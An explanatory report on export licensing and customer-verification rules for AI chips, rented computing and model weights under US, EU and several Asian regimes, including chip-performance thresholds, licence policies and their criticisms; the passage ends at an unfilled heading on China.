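# Export licensing and customer verification for AI chips, rented computing power and AI models

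## What export licences and customer checks are meant to do

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most trade does not need one. Governments require licences for "dual-use" products, which are civilian products that could also serve an army or a weapons programme. The processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models have become a leading example, since the same chip can read hospital scans or help to steer a missile. An inspector cannot tell from the chip how it will be used, so governments expect sellers to find out who their buyers are and what they want the product for. This practice is called "know your customer" (KYC), a term that comes from banking.

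In the United States, the power to license exports of dual-use goods comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress intended the controls to stop exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential at the expense of US security, to hinder terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and to carry out foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. Before imposing controls, officials must weigh the effect on the US economy. Congress also recorded its view in the act that controls generally work less well when one country applies them alone to goods widely available elsewhere.

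In practice, US export controls since the Second World War have had three aims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023): to keep a product out of certain foreign hands, to keep American firms from supplying it even if others will, and to signal disapproval. In the 1970s, for example, the government restricted sales of voice-print analysers to states that jailed dissidents, although those states could probably buy the machines elsewhere. The chip controls have the first aim. *Export Controls* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes them as a way to restrict China's access to semiconductors that could help it build AI-powered military systems. Unlike a signal of disapproval, a policy of denial fails if the goods arrive by another route, so it depends heavily on knowing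 who the buyer really is.

### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs dual-use licensing under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It uses "export" and related terms more broadly than everyday speech does. A single server full of AI chips can illustrate most of the definitions in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. If a Californian firm ships the server to a buyer in Malaysia, that is an export. If the buyer then sells and ships it to a company in Vietnam, that is a reexport, meaning a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the buyer instead gives it to someone else in Kuala Lumpur, that is an in-country transfer, meaning a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country.

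A deemed export is a release of technology to a foreign person inside the United States, and nothing needs to be shipped. If an engineer at the Californian firm teaches a visiting French colleague how to make a controlled chip, BIS treats the lesson as an export to France. The same rule covers source code, the form of a program that people can read and edit. However, a foreign visitor may operate a controlled machine in an American laboratory without a licence, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(B)(1) and ITAR 120.17)*, though giving that visitor the technology behind the machine may require one.

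US-origin goods stay subject to the EAR wherever they go, so a sale between two Asian companies can need a US licence. Whether it does depends on factors such as the chip's performance, the destination, the parties and the intended use.

### Four things a foreign customer can obtain

Someone abroad who wants advanced AI can buy chips or rent time on them over the internet, which the industry calls infrastructure as a service (IaaS). They can also use a finished model that stays on its provider's servers, through an app or a programming interface (API), or get a copy of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has them and enough chips to run them effectively has the model.

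| What the customer obtains | Who holds the item | Can the supplier withdraw it later? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI chip | The customer | No, short of recovering the hardware |
| Rented time on a chip | The data-centre operator | Yes, by cutting off the account |
| Use of a hosted model | The model's provider | Yes, by cutting off the account |
| A copy of a model's weights | The customer, and anyone the customer copies them to | No |

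Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, based their case for checking cloud customers on the difference between chips and rented computing (the first two rows). An exporter cannot recall a chip or control its use, and a buyer can acquire chips a few at a time and combine them into one large system. A cloud operator sells computing by the hour, sees how much each customer uses, and can cut off access at any time. Egan and Heim concluded that governments could control rented computing more precisely than hardware, and they argued against a blanket ban on Chinese customers.

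The argument is sound but limited, because cutting off an account only prevents further use and cannot take back what the customer has already saved. A customer who has trained a model on rented chips can download the weights and leave. In its guidance to exporters, BIS warned cloud companies that weights trained for certain foreign-owned customers were likely to be transferred because they are digital. Users of a hosted model can also keep its answers and train another model on them, a practice known as distillation.

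A company can also "hold" an item without having it on its premises. Since 2016, a company has been able to store controlled technology on a foreign server without exporting it, provided that it encrypts the technology end to end and does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the export happens when the company gives someone abroad the means to read the technology. It also describes a 2014 BIS opinion that customers who use software online without downloading it do not receive an export of software. Whether that opinion applies to advanced AI has since been disputed.

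### What banks do, and how much of it carries over

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s, under the Bank Secrecy Act. For more than a decade regulators did not enforce this rule, and few banks took it seriously. In 1985, as Egan and Heim recount, the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting rose sharply, and so did evasion. Customers split their deposits to stay under the $10,000 threshold, and Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

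The modern form of the check is the Customer Due Diligence Rule, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers and banks have had to follow since May 2018. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four requirements: banks must identify customers and verify their identities, identify the people who own or control a company, understand the purpose of the customer relationship, and keep watching for transactions that look suspicious.

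A bank must identify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of a corporate customer, directly or through other companies, plus one person who runs it. In an example from FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), Betty owns 20 percent of a customer through one holding company and 16⅔ percent through another. Her total is 36⅔ percent, so she counts as a beneficial owner. Carl, who owns only 16⅔ percent through the second company, does not.

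These checks are less thorough than their reputation suggests. A bank can accept what the customer's representative says about the ownership structure, without investigating it, unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on that information. It can also accept a photocopied passport for an owner who is not present. Since February 2026, FinCEN has let banks skip the ownership check when an existing corporate customer opens another account, unless doubts have arisen or the bank's own risk procedures require a new check.

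The identification and verification steps of the routine transfer easily to AI. Egan and Heim expected companies to have the necessary papers on hand, since their banks demand the same ones. Owners' names should be just as easy to collect, although export officials want to know something different about the owners than banks do. Purpose is much harder to check. A customer can declare what it wants computing power for, but the operator may have no way to confirm it. Some clouds sell "confidential" computing, designed so that the operator cannot see the customer's data, and large-scale use of computing can come from either training a model or running one. Egan and Heim suggested looking at the type of cluster a customer orders, how its chips connect and how many hours they run. The operator already has this information, which gives clues to the kind of work but does not reveal whom the work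 is for.

The last step, watching, depends on who holds the item. A bank can monitor a customer because the money moves through its own books, and a cloud operator or the provider of a hosted model can monitor customers in much the same way. A chip seller can't do this after delivery because the chip runs in someone else's building. A company that has handed over a copy of a model's weights can learn how they are used only if the recipient reports back. The banking analogy is therefore strongest for services such as cloud computing and hosted models.

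### Five facts that can disagree

A customer check may try to establish identity (which person or company this is), location, nationality, ownership or purpose. A single question, such as whether the customer is Chinese, cannot cover all of these, because different rules depend on different facts and even an honest customer's answers can support different conclusions.

A hypothetical company writes software for reading hospital scans. It is registered in Singapore and has its only office there. A firm headquartered in Shenzhen owns all of it, and nobody owns more than 10 percent of that firm. The company's chief engineer is a Canadian citizen who often works from Toronto.

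The registration papers are genuine, so an identity check finds no problem. Suppose the company orders advanced chips for its Singapore office. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, the destination alone means the chips need a government licence. The rule covers Singapore and four other countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts buyers with American headquarters or an American parent, but this company has neither.

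If the company instead rents the chips in a data centre somewhere else, its Singapore address is no longer enough to determine whether a licence is needed. The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) presented this change as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

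If the engineer then flies to California and a chip designer there shares controlled know-how, BIS treats this as a deemed export to the country of the engineer's own most recent citizenship or permanent residence. That country is Canada, but it would be Singapore if the engineer had since become a permanent resident there. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an Indian who becomes British counts as British, even if they hold both passports. If the engineer becomes a permanent resident of the United States, the deemed-export rules no longer apply, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

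If the provider of a hosted model checked only internet addresses, it would see a user in Toronto. Location can mean where the company is, where the chip is or where the person is typing, and in this case those are three different countries.

An American bank could also complete its ownership check on this company without recording any link to China. FinCEN's test covers individuals who own at least 25 percent, and this company has none, so the bank need record only one person in charge, who might well be a manager living in Singapore. The export rule applies to the corporate parent, which the bank's test doesn't cover. A cloud operator that copied a bank's form would collect accurate information but miss the fact it most needed, that the company has a Chinese parent.

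Even export law does not always take ownership into account. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy, and sales to them face special restrictions. In September 2025 it extended those restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the Shenzhen parent were on the list, the suspended rule would not currently extend the restrictions to its Singapore subsidiary, but the rule on data centres would still apply to the subsidiary because of where its parent is headquartered.

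The remaining thing to check is the customer's purpose. Everyone in the Singapore office may be telling the truth when they say the computing power is for reading hospital scans, but a certificate of incorporation or a passport cannot show whether the parent company has other plans for the spare capacity.

### The seller's part and the government's

The seller first works out whether the item, destination, buyer or use requires a licence. If so, it applies to BIS with documents about the transaction. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review the application alongside Commerce, and each reviewing agency recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. Agencies escalate disagreements through a formal dispute process. BIS can also check on the foreign buyer before it decides. GAO found that the other departments lacked ready access to all the relevant information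 about an application, and their officials complained that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms.

When the seller concludes that no licence is necessary, the deal can go ahead without an official reviewing it first. The exporter's general duty to check customers is lighter than that of a bank, which must identify new customers even when nothing looks odd. Under the "Know Your Customer" guidance that BIS gives exporters, a seller may take the buyer's word unless a specific rule requires more or there is a warning sign, called a "red flag". One of BIS's examples is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. When a red flag appears, the seller must ask questions and weigh the answers. If doubts remain, it should either drop the sale or put the facts before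 BIS, for instance in a licence application. It may not protect itself by telling its sales staff to avoid the subject. Separate rules cover how much a seller must have known to break the law.

Relying on sellers to check their customers saves the government a great deal of work. According to GAO, the arm of BIS that reviews applications had 218 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, one more than in 2013. A staff of that size cannot interview every chip buyer, and it learns about suspicious buyers mostly when a seller notices something and chooses to report it.

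## When a sale of AI chips needs a US licence

No official reviews a sale that the seller believes to be licence-free, so the seller has to judge correctly whether a licence is needed. For AI chips, the seller considers, in order, how powerful the chip is, where it is going, where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and whether an exception applies. If the seller has to apply for a licence, BIS's published review policy has often made the decision easy to predict.

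### Classifying the chip

BIS lists controlled goods in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an export control classification number (ECCN). AI chips come under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Those already listed for another reason, such as encryption, keep their old code with ".z" added and need the same licences.

The performance tests come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

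TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these steps make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula doubles the rate because the industry counts each step as two operations. Data sheets usually give the doubled figure already, so the seller usually just multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length.

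Nvidia's H200 has a published speed of roughly 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The result is the same for 16-bit operations, which the chip performs at half the speed. When the results for a chip differ, the highest one counts. BIS counts only the speed for ordinary, "dense" calculations. Data sheets often also list a speed twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, and a careless seller could use that figure by mistake.

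The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres (counting only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors). Without it, a buyer could get around a limit on TPP by ordering many small, efficient chips and wiring them together. A chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 6, which puts it in the more tightly controlled group. A chip with the same TPP and an area of 750 square millimetres has a density of 4, which puts it in the less tightly controlled group.

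| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The example chip has more than three times the TPP needed for the upper group. Even Nvidia's A100, from 2020, exceeds the threshold, with a TPP of 4,992. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is in neither group if its TPP is below 4,800, so most ordinary graphics cards are outside both.

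Under the "foreign direct product rule", BIS also controls advanced chips made outside the United States with certain American technology or software. Morrison Foerster note that this rule still applies to chips bound for any country. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips belong in the upper group until someone shows otherwise.

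### The destination

BIS sorts countries into groups by the risks it sees in them. A controlled AI chip needs a licence if it is going to a country in group D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) or D:5 (arms embargo), unless that country is also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of favoured partners. A German university can therefore buy the example chip without a licence, provided nothing else about the sale requires one.

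The November 2026 rule that applied to the hypothetical Singapore company adds Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil to these destinations. The concern is that chips sent there could be diverted; none of the five countries is under an arms embargo. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

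The exclusion for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent applies only if whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips reports to BIS. An American cloud company building a data centre in Malaysia can receive the example chip without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor building nearby has to apply for one. The distinction makes some sense because an American parent has executives and assets within reach of US courts, and the reports give BIS a record of who took delivery. But both sites are equally close to the smugglers BIS is worried about, and a thief or a dishonest local manager can deceive an American owner too.

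This is an interim final rule, so it is already in effect while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. The rule's other main part, a licence requirement for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned companies, applies in every country.

### The headquarters of the ultimate parent

The seller does need a licence if the buyer in Germany is a subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen. The requirement applies to any company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. BIS introduced this test in November 2023 because a rule based only on destination would have let a Chinese company equip a foreign branch without a licence.

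The parent-company test applies in addition to the destination test, so a sale needs a licence if the buyer fails either one. A German carmaker's laboratory in Shanghai has no Chinese parent, but its supplier still needs a licence because the chips would be going to China.

By 2026 some sellers were unsure whether the parent test still applied to the upper group. BIS had put that group under a new worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, then announced in May that it would not enforce the new requirements. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the parent test still applied because it was older than the unenforced rule. The guidance also allowed genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules to keep using chips they already had, until further notice.

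These licence requirements cover shipments and transfers abroad. As of June 2026, eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* exempted deemed exports from them, though a deemed export could still need a licence under other controls on chip technology.

### Exceptions and approved buyers

A licence exception lets the seller go ahead without applying if the sale meets certain conditions. Of the several exceptions specific to AI chips, Advanced Compute Manufacturing concerns production, and two others concern sales to restricted countries and companies. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), the Notified Advanced Computing exception covers sales to D:5 countries, Macau and companies with headquarters there, and the seller must tell BIS first. The Advanced Computing Authorized exception covers other D:1 and D:4 countries and needs no notice. Both cover chips in the lower group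 and powerful chips not meant for data centres, such as the fastest gaming cards. Neither covers the H200, which is a data-centre chip in the upper group.

BIS can also approve the buyer in advance. In October 2024 it opened its validated end-user programme to data centres. An operator that passed one thorough review of its security, its customers and its ties to countries of concern could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. An honest operator faces one delay instead of several, and BIS can examine the whole site, whereas an ordinary application might concern a single order.

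The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has its own scheme, which grew out of an AI deal it made with the US in May 2025. In July 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS moved the country from the missile-technology group to A:5, the group of favoured partners. That would normally have ended the licence requirement for chips, but BIS kept the requirement and exempted a list of approved buyers.

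BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* lists the approved end users. They are the UAE's government agencies, eight American companies and their subsidiaries (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI), and two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42. The UAE government's approval does not extend to state-owned corporations. Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. They must become US companies by that date or apply to keep their approval. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, taking into account their record of complying with export rules. Every end user of a shipment must be on the list, so an approved company cannot receive chips on behalf of one that is not.

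The UAE list gives outsiders little information about why BIS trusts the companies on it, compared with the validated end-user programme. Its published entries contain no security conditions, so the public cannot see what G42 or Core42 promised in return for being listed.

Approval does not override the separate rules on weapons programmes, military users and companies on the Entity List. Those rules can require a licence even for a sale that has passed every step so far.

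### How BIS judges an application

If no exception applies, the departments that review the seller's application follow a policy that BIS publishes for each kind of item and buyer. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Under a presumption of approval, they expect to grant it. In a case-by-case review, officials presume neither outcome and weigh the particular buyer, use and risk, but they may still refuse.

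For high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, the starting point depended on who was buying. Under the regulation as of June 2026, a shipment to China had a presumption of approval if neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese buyer faced a presumption of denial. BIS was stricter about AI processors. Even the German carmaker's Shanghai laboratory faced a presumption of denial, unless its chips qualified for the policy that BIS introduced in January 2026.

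The starting point also affects how many companies apply. When BIS moved some chips for China to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. It expected the UAE list to reduce applications by about 50 a year.

### The January 2026 policy for China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to approved customers in China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory, often limits how fast the chip can run a large model. By the makers'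 published figures, the H200 is well within the limits, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Reexports from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States before it can go to China. It would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff on entry, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). President Trump imposed the tariff on these chips the day before the policy took effect.

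The applicant also has to certify a long list of facts, and the evidence for them comes from different places.

| What the applicant must show | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| The chip performs as described | An independent American laboratory |
| The sale will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from US customers | The applicant's own supply data |
| Total exports of the product to China and Macau stay within half of US shipments, measured in TPP | Sales records |
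| No military, weapons-related or blacklisted party will use the chips, on site or remotely | The applicant's confirmation, which depends on what the buyer discloses |
| The buyer screens its own customers | The buyer's description of its procedures |
| Who the remote users from eight named places will be | The buyer, or another party that knows |
| The site is physically secure | The applicant's description |

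The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It checks a sample from every shipment. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's status at any time and for any reason, and exporters who use that laboratory lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. This is the best-verified part of the policy, but the testing establishes only that the chip is what the seller claims, and an accurately described H200 can still end up in a military laboratory.

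The conditions on remote users address that danger. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, the list could include nearly all the customers it plans to give access to the chips. However, the list covers only the customers planned at the time of the application, and a cloud company keeps taking on new ones.

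The applicant must also verify that the buyer will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop a cloud customer from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s. Several Chinese developers routinely publish their models' weights. BIS did not discuss open-weight publication in the rule, and the condition would be hard to enforce once the weights were online.

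BIS has promised to check relevant parts of the certifications routinely. It estimated that the additional paperwork would take 28.3 hours a year for all 100 expected applications, or about 17 minutes each, which seems optimistic for a form that covers global factory capacity and a foreign company's customers. Exporters also have to vouch for statements they may be unable to test. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns them about the compliance burden and the risk in the certifications themselves.

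Under the January policy, a company in Shenzhen can get case-by-case review if it applies for H200s for its own data centre there, but it still faces a presumption of denial if it wants the same chips for a subsidiary in Germany. BIS did not explain the difference, and it is hard to see a security reason for it, since American officials would probably find it easier to inspect the German site.

### The worldwide system that BIS abandoned

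In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, under which every foreign sale of an upper-group chip would have needed a licence unless an exception applied. BIS said it aimed to regulate the spread of the most advanced models and large clusters of chips, and the rule also covered some model weights. Applications for sales to a short list of close allies would have had a presumption of approval. Most other countries would have had the same presumption up to an allocation of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 of the example chip, and a policy of denial beyond it. A government could have doubled its country's allocation by giving the United States assurances. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, citing concerns that it could hold back American innovation and complicate relations with partner countries,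 according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. Some of its ideas remain in narrower forms. The UAE deal trades access to chips for a government's cooperation, as the assurances would have done, and the January policy for China makes customer screening and site security conditions of a licence. The limit on Chinese sales to half of US shipments is also a kind of allocation, though it grows with the American market.

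### Too loose, too strict or too unpredictable?

Many members of Congress think the controls are too loose. On 12 January 2026, the day before BIS issued its new policy for China, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over foreigners' use of controlled chips through the cloud. BIS accepted part of the criticism in November, when it said that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train advanced models that support weapons development and cyber-espionage. The same reasoning counts against letting such companies buy the chips, which BIS had begun to consider ten months earlier.

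The ceiling on those sales is also higher than it may look, because it applies to each product separately and counts every unit shipped to US customers since the product's launch. Once Americans have bought 100,000 H200s, China's limit for that chip reaches 50,000, which is roughly what the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a middle-ranking country for all its upper-group chips over three years. If Americans have bought a million, the limit is 500,000. In the policy's defence, BIS can refuse any application, and the United States keeps at least twice as much of each licensed product, along with all the newer chips. But an adversary's military could do harm with less than half of America's computing power, so the ratio protects the American lead better than it prevents dangerous uses.

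The main argument for looser rules is that strict ones harm American companies. In its comments on the Diffusion Rule, SIA (2025), the trade association for American chip makers, stressed that leadership in semiconductors supports the country's economy and security. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, similarly defended the H200 sales by saying that controlled exports to China would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Sales abroad do pay for research, and a customer who cannot get American chips has a reason to support a rival supplier.

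That argument is weaker when factories cannot make enough chips to meet demand, because a chip sold to China is then one that another customer would have bought, and the seller gains little from the Chinese market. BIS evidently took shortages seriously, since it made applicants prove that US customers would not have to wait, but it gave buyers in allied countries no such protection. The argument is stronger for places like Malaysia and Brazil, where most buyers have no connection to a Chinese company and now have to apply for a licence that their American competitors can avoid.

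The complaint about unpredictability is the best supported, and much of the evidence comes from BIS. For about eighteen months after May 2025, the published regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes the industry confusion that made the May 2026 guidance necessary. The November rule then took effect four days after its text first became public. Its authorship was also unusual. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so companies used to dealing with BIS could not assume that its officials had shaped the policy.

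Some of this is hard to avoid, because buyers could stock up if BIS gave months of notice before restricting sales to their country. Congress has exempted export rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first. The November rule protects some shipments that were already on their way, for 30 days. But the need for secrecy before a new rule doesn't explain why BIS left an abandoned rule in the regulations for a year and a half. A small exporter without specialist lawyers could easily have applied for licences it did not need or, worse, concluded that the parent test had lapsed.

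## How other governments license AI chips and software

An exporter with American approval still needs any approval required by the country the goods leave, and in some cases by the countries they pass through. Most of the governments important to the chip trade start from the same international list of controlled goods, but they have added to it in different ways, largely because the countries that maintain the list can no longer agree on additions.

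### The common list and why it fell behind

The list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 42 countries use to coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Russia and every EU state except Cyprus, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). China, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not members. Members change the list by consensus, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes it as politically rather than legally binding. Each government writes the list into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

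Decisions require consensus, so any member can block them. SIPRI reports that Russia blocked several additions, and that a growing number of states and the EU then adopted their own controls. Members still agree on less contested items, and in December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes. The chair's summary of the year does not mention AI chips.

The older entries also measure the wrong thing for AI. The main test for computers is "adjusted peak performance", which *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) reproduces in EU law. It counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, which physicists need for simulations, while AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer. The exporter multiplies each processor's 64-bit speed, in trillions of operations a second, by 0.9 for a "vector" processor or 0.3 for any other, then adds up the results. A computer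 needs a licence if it scores above 70.

By Nvidia's published figures, a server with eight H200s scores at least 82 (8 × 34 × 0.3). A server with eight of the newer B300s is much faster at AI work, but it scores 9 at most because it performs only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations a second. A government that relied on this test alone would control the older server but not the newer one.

### The European Union's list

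The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) limits what the Commission can add to the EU's common list. Additions should follow from commitments that the member states have accepted in the international regimes. To get around the blockage at Wassenaar, the member states told the Commission in May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", and the Commission based new entries on these. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *EU updates dual-use control list*, notes that the entries carry numbers in a separate "500" series.

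One EU entry, in force since 15 November 2025, covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more, and another covered the computers that contain them. The EU used the American formula for TPP, but its higher threshold left out Nvidia's A100, which is in the upper American group. The EU entry for chips also set no threshold for performance density, so it left out some smaller chips in that group.

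One of the two examples the official text uses to illustrate the threshold is wrong. It gives 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second as enough to reach 6,000, but 300 × 16 is 4,800, which is the American threshold. The correct figure is 375 trillion. The drafters probably adapted an American example and forgot to update this number.

The EU has since expanded its list of controlled integrated circuits, in a revision that took effect on 20 November 2026, according to the trade-software company AEB's *Check your material master*. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists chips with "one or more digital processing units" among the additions. Exporters whose chips fell outside the 2025 entry therefore have to check them against the revised list.

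EU member states can also keep their own control lists. Finland controlled AI chips for more than a year before the EU did. According to *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force*, by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, exporters should use the Finnish entry when only that one applies. The barrister Maya Lester explains in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) that other member states may also require a licence for items on Finland's list.

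A listed item needs authorisation for any destination outside the EU, though general authorisations cover many low-risk exports in advance. This basic requirement does not depend on the nationality of the buyer's parent company. Suppose a Dutch distributor sells H200s to the German subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen. The sale generally needs no EU licence because the chips stay inside the EU's customs territory, but it does need an American one because the buyer's parent company is in China.

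### Unlisted goods, end-use statements and electronic exports

The EU regulation also has a "catch-all" clause for unlisted goods. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that an item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported military goods. An exporter that knows of such a purpose must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

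EU countries differ on whether suspicion alone obliges an exporter to apply for a licence. According to the *Information Note* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, 15 member states and parts of Belgium require a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspecting one of these uses. Germany, France, the Netherlands and eight others do not. A Finnish company with such grounds must therefore apply for a licence, but a German company need not until it knows more or hears from the authorities.

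The gap is larger for China. The EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration, but the regulation counts only embargoes imposed by formal decisions of the Council, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the United Nations. Read literally, the clause therefore does not cover ordinary Chinese military use. This has mattered less for the fastest processors since AI chips were listed in 2025, but the gap remains for equipment below the thresholds.

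An exporter applying for an individual licence normally has to supply an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the item and for what, though national authorities can waive this requirement. Officials can compare the statement with other evidence, and having it on file makes a lie easier to prove later, but it is still the buyer's own account.

The EU's definition of an export, as reproduced by EU Monitor, includes sending software abroad by email "or any other electronic means". A company in Munich that emails a controlled chip-design program to Boston needs the same authorisation as if it had posted the program on a disk. The regulation's preamble says there should be general licences or a shared interpretation for transfers to a cloud, so that companies do not need a separate licence each time they back up a file. The EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export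 rule, although it controls some technical assistance to foreign visitors when a weapons use is involved.

The member states, not the Commission, decide licence applications, so companies deal with 27 national systems applying the same EU law. The Commission is now evaluating the regulation and held a public consultation on it from July to October 2026.

### Britain, the Netherlands and East Asia

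The United Kingdom runs its own licensing system. Since 2022 it has treated China as an embargoed destination under its controls on military use, so an exporter that knows a computer is going to the Chinese army must tell the government, even if the computer is not on the control list. In 2024 the UK also added national controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology.

The most important Dutch export controls cover the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The national control list covers lithography, deposition, etching and measuring equipment, as well as related software and technology. It applies to every destination outside the EU but mainly affects Chinese factories. Refusing a licence for one machine can prevent the production of many thousands of chips, so these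 licences may do more to limit China's computing power than European controls on processors.

Japan also concentrates on production, and in 2023 it added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export controls. According to the Japanese company Timewell, Japan licenses dual-use goods under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act and lists the items controlled under the Wassenaar Arrangement in a domestic table.

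South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Besides licensing exports, it controls the transfer of designated "national core technologies", including some for making memory chips. A company that developed such a technology with state funding needs government approval to transfer it abroad, and other companies must report the transfer. These rules may therefore apply to a Korean firm that wants to equip a factory in China, even if it sends no finished chips there.

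Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI processors, is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement because of its diplomatic position, but it bases its dual-use list on the EU's. Exporters of "strategic high-tech commodities" need a permit. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to its own list of restricted parties. Before that, American law was the main constraint on Taiwanese exporters dealing with either company.

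### China as target and licensor

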